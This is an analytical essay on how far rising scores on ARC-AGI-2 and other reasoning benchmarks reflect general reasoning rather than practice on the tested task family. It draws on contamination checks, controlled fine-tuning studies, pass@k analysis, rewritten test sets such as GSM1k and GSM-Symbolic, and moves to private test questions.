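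The released o3 scored 2.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, against 53 percent on ARC-AGI-1. The two benchmarks share a format, so familiarity with it, from the web or elsewhere, helped very little once the tasks combined several rules. Any preparation that helped later models on ARC-AGI-2 must have taught them much more than what an ARC puzzle looks like.

### What the laboratories say about their training

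OpenAI's statements about o3 are more specific than most. An OpenAI employee wrote in December 2024 that ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training material and that the final model had received no further fine-tuning for ARC. Chollet added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated synthetic ARC puzzles, and that the public training set exists for developers to train on. At the presentation, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to say both that OpenAI targets the benchmark and that it had done no specific work for it, but part of the sentence is inaudible in the recording.

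The April account of o3-preview is less precise than the December one. In April, ARC Prize quotes OpenAI as having used 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which, taken literally, would include evaluation tasks. The December wording, which limits the 75 percent to the training set, is probably correct. ARC Prize itself adds that the released model is likely to have had some indirect exposure to the puzzles because they are public.

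Much less evidence is available about the models that solved ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompanied their models in 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, and all four worked with the Foundation on testing. But the Foundation's reports quote no statement from Google about the ARC data in Gemini 3's training, or from Anthropic or xAI about their own models.

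The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) states as fact that laboratories "are now tuning their systems to master ARC's specific logic", but cites no laboratory, document or employee to support this.

The lack of statements about training on ARC-like puzzles is weak evidence either way. Generating a million such puzzles would break no rule, but disclosing it would make a company's score less impressive, and a company that had done nothing of the kind would rarely think to say so. Training sets also contain so much material from so many sources that a company may not know how many ARC-like puzzles it has collected.

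### Longer reasoning

A model can score higher without new training by reasoning for longer, and reasoning lengths vary widely. Chollet and colleagues report that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The extra text lets a model test an idea against the example pairs and try another if it fails. Some of the extra text is unnecessary, though, since 96 tokens were enough for that task.

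For o3, longer reasoning made little difference on ARC-AGI-2. Going from low to medium effort doubled the cost per task and raised the score from 1.9 to 2.9 percent, a gain of about one task in 120. In June 2025, ARC Prize listed o3-pro, a costlier version, at 4.9 percent for $7.55 a task, while o3 at high effort scored 6.5 percent for $0.83. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports much higher scores for that model, 88.3 percent at high effort and 90.4 percent at maximum effort.

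So the effort setting had little effect on the scores of either the weak models or the strong ones, and raising it wouldn't bring o3 to the level of Opus 5. Longer reasoning may matter more in the middle range, where a model has most of the ideas that a puzzle requires and needs time to find the right combination. To benefit from 138,000 tokens, a model must also be able to keep a long line of thought on track. It learns this in training, which could be general training on mathematics and code or practice on puzzles.

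### Software around the model

Late in 2025, the start-up Poetiq raised a commercial model's score without changing the model's weights. Poetiq's harness prompts the model to write a program for each puzzle, runs the program on the example pairs and returns any errors to the model for correction. It repeats this in several independent runs and combines the results. In tests that the Foundation verified, the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 percent at $0.81 a task to 54 percent at $31 a task. Poetiq reports a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5 for about $60 a task.

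The ARC-AGI-2 score could therefore be raised by 23 points without further training, at 38 times the cost. The result doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro had already trained on ARC tasks when it scored the first 31 percent. Poetiq said that its own system had never trained on ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but The Decoder points out that the underlying models might have.

A harness is an alternative to training, but it can also be aimed at one benchmark. Poetiq's software relies on the solved examples that come with every ARC puzzle, because a program can be tested on them. When an observer objected that the method might not transfer to practical work, Poetiq answered that the ARC solver is specialized but the larger system behind it is meant for general use. Chollet and colleagues also describe the harnesses they had seen so far as specific to one field, though they expect general ones to follow.

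They also expected companies to build such improvements into their own products. Within weeks, GPT-5.2 matched the harness's score on its own, for about a sixteenth of the price. OpenAI may have trained it to propose, test and correct ideas within a single reasoning chain, much as Poetiq's software does from outside. That training could have used programming tasks or ARC puzzles, and we can't tell which from the score.

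In late December, Poetiq reported 75 percent with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a task. That figure comes from the public evaluation tasks, so subtracting GPT-5.2's 52.9 percent from it doesn't isolate the harness's contribution. Poetiq also compared its result with a human average of 60 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which tasks this average covers, so the claim to have surpassed people is less secure than it sounds.

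### Progress on other tests

Commercial models also improved at many tasks besides ARC puzzles, which would not have happened if laboratories had only practised those puzzles. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reported that o3-preview, which scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1, also raised the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 25 percent and made large gains on programming tests. Chollet and colleagues note that in 2025 reasoning systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score in the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. Over the life of ARC-AGI-2, scores also rose on FrontierMath's hardest tier and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields.

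Practice on coloured grids can't teach a model enough number theory to solve an olympiad problem, so the models' reasoning must have improved more broadly. Some of that improvement very likely raised their ARC scores, but training aimed at the benchmark may have raised them too.

The comparison is also not fully independent. Olympiad problems are new each year, but they are a familiar kind of task with decades of published examples. Mathematics and programming also suit the verified fine-tuning loop about as well as ARC does. Scores on all these tests could have risen together because laboratories trained their models for each test separately. A model would then look general because it had been prepared for many kinds of task, and outsiders can hardly tell which kinds a commercial model has never been trained on.

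By the summer of 2026, ARC-AGI-2 had also become too easy to measure further progress. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July and GPT-6 scored 95.0 percent in September, a difference of about three tasks. On the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent and GPT-6 scored either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the Foundation's list.

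## Controlled training experiments: does practice on one family of puzzles carry over?

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without its ARC-like puzzles to see what score it would have had. With open models, researchers can choose the training material, keep the rest the same and measure the effect on both the practised tasks and others.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They used two well-known tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. To measure this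 lead, they fitted the following formula:

```
A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r
```

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining computation, and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The newer models may have been better in general, or may have had more practice on such questions. By late 2023, some developers were adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. A developer can also prepare a model less visibly, by choosing which ordinary documents to train it on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the top tenth of the text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call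 all such practices "training on the test task" and do not consider them cheating.

The researchers could not remove this practice from the newer models, so they gave it to every model. Each model trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before taking MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before taking GSM8K. The newer models' estimated lead then fell to −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K. The standard errors were 0.9 and 3.2 points, so the newer models could still have been a few points ahead on GSM8K.

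Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately reproduced the lead. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the same material, and the copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further training for both groups closed the gap again. Practice on the test task is therefore enough to produce a lead this large, though other causes could too.

One experiment shows that some of the practice taught a question format. On ARC Challenge, a science test unrelated to the ARC puzzles, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model usually judges which answer is the most probable continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead on either test in this format, but they had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished when the researchers removed the listed options. Skill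 at multiple-choice questions would explain this pattern, but memorized test questions would not.

The result for mathematics is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 problems may teach an older model mathematics as well as the test format. If it then catches up with a newer model, the two had similar potential, but the newer model's original lead may still have reflected real mathematical skill. The same training reduced the newer models' lead on each of five harder tests, but a significant lead remained on two, MMLU Pro and the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The training material had not been adapted to these tests, so the remaining lead could mean either that the newer models were better or that the material was poorly matched to the tests.

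### What equal preparation does to rankings

If models differ in how well they are prepared for each test, different tests should rank them differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training set, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after.

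Kendall's τ measures agreement between two tests as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average rose from 0.52 before the preparation to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, this means that two tests disagreed on the order of 24 percent of pairs, on average, before the preparation and 12 percent after it. The share of variation in scores explained by a single underlying factor also rose, from 70 to 86 percent, and that factor correlated with the amount of pretraining computation.

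After equal preparation, a model's rank on one test better predicts its rank on others. This supports the view that unequal practice distorts direct comparisons. However, the study covered only models of up to 14 billion weights and mostly multiple-choice tests, and Zhang and colleagues note that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning.

For reasoning tests, the result also depends on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared one model with four different reasoning datasets and found that its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. They therefore developed a method that needs almost no outside material:

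1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, so that it learns the format.
2. Continue on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts.

A majority vote can only reinforce answers that the model already gives often. If a base model catches up after this training, it probably had most of the ability beforehand. Catching up after training on 600,000 worked problems would be weaker evidence of that. Scores were almost the same on a half of the test questions kept out of training, which suggests that the gain did not come from fitting the model to the particular questions it trained on.

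Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model specialized in mathematics, and to versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. Among models with 7 billion weights, those versions had outscored the base model by an average of 27 points in published results. Once all the models had the same preparation, that lead almost vanished. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill stayed ahead. Its developers had used distillation, which means training a smaller model on text written by a stronger one. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning in such comparisons may therefore be familiarity with the task, but training on a stronger model's reasoning can add an advantage that remains after equal preparation.

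### Training on generated puzzles and testing elsewhere

Giving models equal preparation for a test shows how much practice affects their scores on that test. To see whether the benefit carries over, researchers train a model on generated puzzles and then test it on other tasks.

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 task generators with automatic checks, covering subjects from algebra to games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights already fine-tuned to follow instructions. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the proper output format earned another 0.2.

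They first trained on some kinds of task in a category and tested on a kind they had left out. The score rose from 5.0 to 16.7 percent in algebra, from 89.7 to 96.0 in arithmetic, and from 0 to 3.3 in games. They then trained on one category and tested on others:

| Tested on | Before training | After algebra | After algorithms | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 52.9% | – | 45.6% |
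| Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% | – | 16.4% | – |
| Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6% | – | – | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 23.2% | – | 6.8% |
| Graphs | 19.8% | – | – | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| Games | 8.4% | 9.2% | – | 7.6% | – |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% | – | – | 4.3% |

Some of these gains are large, and Stojanovski and colleagues see them as strong evidence of general reasoning skills. But they compared the trained models only with the untrained one, so their results don't separate better reasoning from better formatting. A model that scores under 1 percent in geometry may be failing partly because it doesn't present its answers properly, and the training rewarded proper presentation. Training on algebra or games didn't help with ARC puzzles. Scores there fell slightly, though a 2-point drop from such a low level may be noise.

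Tests from outside the collection gave mixed results. After training on generated mathematics tasks, the Qwen model rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on MATH, far more than chance would explain. A Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1 points. Both gained half a point on GSM8K, less than the standard error of more than one point.

### Logic puzzles and mathematics

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) used 35 kinds of logic puzzle, including Sudoku and ciphers. They trained a base model with 7 billion weights on about 16,000 easier puzzles and one with 32 billion weights on about 33,000 harder puzzles. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise. The table gives their results on held-out puzzles of the same kinds, on two independent logic tests (KOR-Bench and BBEH) and on two mathematics tests.

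| Model | Same kinds of puzzle | KOR-Bench | BBEH | AIME 2024 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 2.8 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 64.6 |
| 7B instruct | 9.0 | 38.6 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 76.4 |
| 7B trained on puzzles | 44.4 | 48.1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 71.8 |
| 32B base | 1.6 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 68.6 |
| 32B instruct | 12.0 | 54.7 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 82.2 |
| 32B trained on puzzles | 52.9 | 62.2 | 25.5 | 19.6 | 82.0 |
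| 32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 33.0 | 66.6 | 19.2 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

The puzzle-trained models scored higher than the base models on every test. But base models often do badly because they have not learned to follow instructions, so Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions are a fairer comparison. Compared with its instruction-tuned counterpart, the larger puzzle-trained model scored 41 points higher on the same kinds of puzzle, 8 higher on each of the two logic tests, 10 higher on AIME and no higher on MATH 500. AIME has only 30 questions, so 10 points is about three questions. The smaller model did worse than its instruction-tuned counterpart on BBEH and MATH 500.

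The logic tests also partly overlap with the practised family, because Liu and colleagues took some of their training puzzle types from BBEH and its predecessor. They checked that no training puzzle was identical to a test question, but this rules out only exact copies. Mathematics is further from the training puzzles, although some of them involve arithmetic, such as the game of 24, in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24. The larger model nearly matched the instruction-tuned version on MATH 500 without training on mathematics problems, which is evidence of some transfer. Still, the distilled model's AIME score is more than three times as high, so logic puzzles were a poor substitute for reasoning learned from a stronger model.

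*SynLogic* includes ARC-AGI among its 35 puzzle types, with data taken from an existing open collection. Several of the researchers worked at MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops language models, and their stated aim was to improve general reasoning. A model could in this way practise ARC puzzles "incidentally", in the Foundation's word, without anyone trying to raise its ARC score. The inclusion of ARC puzzles doesn't show that MiniMax or any other company trained a commercial model on them.

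### Enigmata and faulty checks

Enigmata, which Chen and colleagues released in 2025, pairs 36 kinds of puzzle with automatic verifiers. Its test set contains 1,901 puzzles, according to *SAT-RL* (2026), and most kinds contribute 60 each. The test largely uses the same kinds of puzzle that a model trains on, so it measures improvement within that family.

Chen and colleagues also reported that puzzle training carried over to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) objects to the earlier evidence for such transfer. Some studies mixed mathematics problems into the training, and those problems could have produced the gain themselves. Others tested mainly on easier mathematics, with one attempt per problem.

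Even the gain within the family can be misleading if the verifiers are faulty. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes repairs to Enigmata, which it then reuses. For two kinds of puzzle, the verifier accepted only one stored solution although others were valid. Training against such a verifier could teach a model which solution the generator tends to store, which would raise its score without making it better at the puzzle. The repaired version also omits the crosswords, because the generator had filled them with invented letters.

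### New ability, or the same ability used more reliably?

A model may improve because training taught it to solve problems it could not solve before. Or training may have made it more likely to find solutions it could already produce occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

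```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two types of problem. The base model solves type A in 10 percent of attempts and type B in 2 percent. After training, it solves type A in 80 percent of attempts and never solves type B.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 11% | 36% | 96% |
| Trained model | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

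The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt per puzzle, but with 128 attempts the base model solves nearly all the puzzles and the trained model solves only half.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems before the training than after it.

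With so many attempts, a model may reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The untrained model produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that this kind of training mostly makes existing solutions more likely and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Like Wang and Heckel, they found that distillation is different, because a stronger model can supply ways of reasoning that the smaller one lacks.

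The result is plausible, since a model trained in the usual way learns nothing from problems it never solves. *ArgGYM* (2026) gives an example from training on puzzles about conflicting arguments. For one kind of puzzle, only one of the 2,480 answers sampled during training earned the reward, and the model solved none of these puzzles in tests before or after training.

### How much the distinction matters

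A developer may be able to raise a benchmark score just by making a model more reliable. In the example above, training raises the score with two attempts, the number ARC-AGI-2 allows, from 11 to 48 percent without making any new problems solvable. On a leaderboard, these gains would look the same as gains from newly acquired reasoning.

The distinction also becomes less clear when a problem takes many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would almost always all fail. If training raises its success rate per step to 95 percent, it solves the problem in 36 percent of attempts. The model has learned no new kind of step, yet it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. This matters for ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules.

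Training that starts with shorter problems could produce such an effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range, but argues that training on problems of rising difficulty, called a curriculum, can extend it. Stojanovski and colleagues had tested a simple version, in which a model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving on to longer ones when it did well enough. It learned faster than a model that practised on all lengths at once, and did better on the longest words. They did not measure whether either model could already spell those words backwards before training if given hundreds of attempts, so the result does not settle whether a curriculum extends the base model's range.

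Their result for games, where a model went from 0 to 3.3 percent, is also inconclusive. They tested 50 problems in each of three runs. A model that solved each problem 1 percent of the time would have a 22 percent chance of failing all 150 attempts, so the initial score of zero does not prove that the tested model lacked the ability.

Stronger evidence would come from a model that trains only on puzzles and then solves hard mathematics problems it could not solve in hundreds of attempts before the training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* describes such an experiment, with an extra reward for unusual reasoning. In this dispute, the evidence on standard training favours Yue and colleagues, but their results leave open what better methods could achieve.

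### What makes practice carry over

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) is the best-controlled of these transfer studies. It uses generated logic problems at five levels of expressiveness, which is the range of logical relations the problems can contain. After about 100 training steps at each level, the average score on outside benchmarks had risen 2.3 to 6.3 points from 49.4 percent, with larger gains at each higher level. Since the amount of training was about the same, the difference must come largely from the content of the problems.

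The study also has two controls that *SynLogic* and *REASONING GYM* lack. In one, the model learned by supervised fine-tuning, and in the other it received rewards regardless of whether its answers were right. Neither reproduced the gains. If the puzzles had only taught the model to write longer answers or use the right format, the second control should have produced similar gains.

*ReSyn* also reports that variety mattered. It used a language model to write both the tasks and the programs that check them, and a model with 7 billion weights trained on these tasks achieved a relative improvement of 27 percent on BBEH. Removing some of the variety reduced the benefit. Liu and colleagues measured a score of 12.4 percent for the same model before such training, and from that level the improvement would be about 3 percentage points. At the other extreme, a small ARC model that Nguyen and Trinh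 trained on tasks from 72 programs improved greatly on those tasks but not at all on real ARC tasks.

The benefit also depends on how similar the tasks are, and similarity of method seems to matter more than similarity of content. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions that require combining several invented facts. To name a fictional mayor's birthplace, for example, a model might first have to work out who the mayor is. The models then did better on similar questions about the real world, where the invented facts could not help. In *ArgGYM*, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 20.4 to 53.3 percent on new puzzles from the practised family. Of 13 outside benchmarks, it improved only on those closest in form to the puzzles, which also state their rules and exceptions explicitly.

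A model's prior knowledge also limits what it can gain from practice. Liu and colleagues had to remove eight kinds of puzzle from the smaller model's training because it never solved any of them, even in easier versions. The larger model could practise on them. Differences in earlier training may also explain why generated mathematics tasks helped the Qwen model much more than the Llama model, although Stojanovski and colleagues did not test this.

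In the studies that measured gains both on the practised family of puzzles and on other tasks, practice helped much more on the practised family. A laboratory that trained heavily on ARC puzzles should therefore expect a large gain on ARC and perhaps a small one on other reasoning tests. A small gain on other tests is weak evidence against targeting, because targeting could also produce it. A large gain on distant tasks would be harder to explain by targeting.

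### From small open models to frontier models

The puzzle-trained models in *REASONING GYM* and *SynLogic* had between 3 and 32 billion weights, and training in the transfer studies was often short. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* compares models after about 100 steps, and Stojanovski and colleagues used 600 to 800 for their tests on outside benchmarks, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Longer training on more kinds of task might build more general methods. *RLVE* (2025), for example, provides 400 kinds of environment, including sorting tasks that a program could do instantly. It includes them because working through the steps may teach a model to break problems down and check its own work.

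A larger model also solves more hard tasks at least occasionally, so more of its attempts can serve as training material. This makes practice on difficult puzzles more productive and could increase both the benchmark gain and the transfer. But a frontier model has probably practised on many kinds of puzzle already. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models gained far more from the extra preparation than newer ones, which seemed to have had much of it before. Another round of puzzles might likewise add little to a frontier model's general reasoning, while still raising its score on a family it had not yet covered.

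None of these studies trained a large model on ARC puzzles alone and measured its reasoning elsewhere, so the size of that transfer is unknown. Giving two models the same practice could at least show how much of the progress on ARC-AGI-2 depends on practice. Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public, scored 42.4 percent without special preparation. Researchers could fine-tune it and an older Qwen model of similar size on the same large set of ARC-like puzzles, then test both on new ones. If the older model caught up, practice would probably explain much of the newer one's lead. If it stayed far behind after both had stopped improving with practice, the newer model must have gained something that the puzzles alone do not teach.

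## Retesting on new, altered or secret questions

Researchers who can't retrain a commercial model can still change the questions. They write new ones of the same kind and difficulty after the model's training has ended, or alter the surface details of old ones, and compare the model's score on these with its score on the originals. A model that has memorized answers should do worse on the new or altered questions.

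The size of the drop also depends on how well the model does without its memorized answers. Suppose a model has memorized a share m of the old test and solves any other question with probability q:

```
old score = m + (1 − m)·q
new score = q
drop      = m·(1 − q)
```

A model that has memorized half of a test will score 25 points lower on new questions if it can solve half of them, but only 2.5 points lower if it can solve 95 percent. A retest may therefore fail to reveal that a strong model had already seen much of the test, though in that case its old score was also nearly accurate.

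A score can also fall because the new questions are harder. To check for this, researchers give both the old and the new questions to a reference model that cannot have seen either. If the reference model loses 3 points and the suspect model loses 10, about 7 points need another explanation. The subtraction is rough, because weak and strong models lose points at different rates as questions get harder.

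A retest with questions of the same kind cannot distinguish general reasoning from practice on the whole task family.

| Main source of the old score | New questions of the same kind | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Score falls | Score falls |
| Practice on the whole task family | Score holds | Score falls |
| General reasoning | Score holds | Score holds |

### Newly written school problems

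The school mathematics test GSM8K has been public since 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new counterpart that people wrote without help from language models. The problem writers looked at three GSM8K problems and made up new ones with the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if their answer differed from the intended one. The researchers kept 1,205 of 2,108 problems, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

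The researchers checked in three ways how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Some newer models scored lower on the new problems, the worst by 8 points, and almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse. For a model that solves 80 percent of both sets, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to explain a drop of 8. Even the overfit models could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

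The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, lost little or no accuracy on the new problems. Either their developers had kept the test out of the training data, or the models were good enough to solve new problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The result therefore doesn't show that the leading models had never been trained on GSM8K.

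Memorization explains only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models, trained with synthetic data, assigned that text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose published training data contain a few GSM8K problems, showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Practice on close variants of GSM8K problems would help more with GSM8K than with GSM1k, so a retest could detect the effect of that practice.

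### New names and numbers

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and keeps the reasoning steps the same. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. It also included harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

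| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range for the altered ones. Memorization could explain this, but the evidence is weaker than the count makes it look. The results list identical scores for some base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and the altered problems have slightly larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues also objected to the statistical test. With only 100 original problems, a score near 90 percent has a standard error of 3 points, as large as many of the drops. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics'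 assumptions, which they don't share.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five from the total, although small kiwis count too. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. That is too strong a claim about o1-preview, the best model they tested, which still solved 77 percent of such problems.

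These results are consistent with training on the same task family. School problems rarely contain a number that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on thousands of them may learn to use every number. GPT-4o's score didn't fall when only the names and numbers changed, but it fell 32 points when the problems included a number that wasn't needed. In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra condition. It improved slightly on new problems of that type but did worse on problems with two extra conditions.

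### Questions cut off partway

A more direct way to look for memorization is to give a model part of a question and see whether it can complete the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" from a problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems. The full question is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. The model wrote the missing part word for word and solved the problem. It couldn't have worked out the missing words by reasoning, so it must have seen the question before.

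The table gives the share of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 percent of the cut-off questions on MATH-500, compared with 2 percent on LiveMathBench.

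This helps explain why several teams had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, but did little for Llama models. Wu and colleagues reproduced the result on MATH-500 and attributed it to the limit on how far an update may change a token's probability, which is 20 percent up or down in their example. If a token starts at 0.5, random updates can push it past either limit, and the corrections roughly cancel. If it starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only possible correction is upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs that were already very likely, which on a memorized test include the right answers.

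To rule out memorized answers, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. On these problems, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. Correct rewards still worked, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with them did better than the best of its 16 attempts before training. The comparison is imperfect because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new.

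The finding also weakens some of the evidence that practice on puzzles carries over to mathematics. Stojanovski and colleagues, whose Qwen model gained far more than their Llama model, tested on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. Liu and colleagues used MATH-500. If the models in these studies had memorized some of the problems, part of the gain may have come from better recall of answers. Wu and colleagues did not test the same model sizes, so this is only a possibility.

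### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid can come from a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend, such as "paint every bar of three cells or more" in the task with the grey bars. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues study this with ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles built around basic concepts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reports a large gap between people and the best models of that time. Later models do much better on ARC, so the group's newer work also examines how the models reach their answers.

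*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged these rules by hand, along with rules written by people. Judging a model's rule is useful only if the model applied the rule it stated. In almost all cases the stated rule matched the model's grid, even when the grid was wrong. This makes an invented explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, since a model could find its answer one way and then describe a different rule that fits.

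Another method is to run a rule on more inputs, as Beger, Yi and Mitchell do in *PotARCin* with programs that solve a puzzle.

Neither method measures how much practice a model has had. A model trained on many puzzles about comparing lengths might well state the intended rule, because it learned that rule in training. If a model reaches a correct grid through a shortcut, the grid overstates what the model has understood, whether or not anyone trained it for the test.

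### An index that moved to private tests

In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, moved much of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, to private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September that it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming" and dropping GPQA Diamond, a science test that models had saturated. The next version raised the weight of tests with private tasks or answers from 40 to 45 percent, according to a company post in the archive of The Code, a newsletter.

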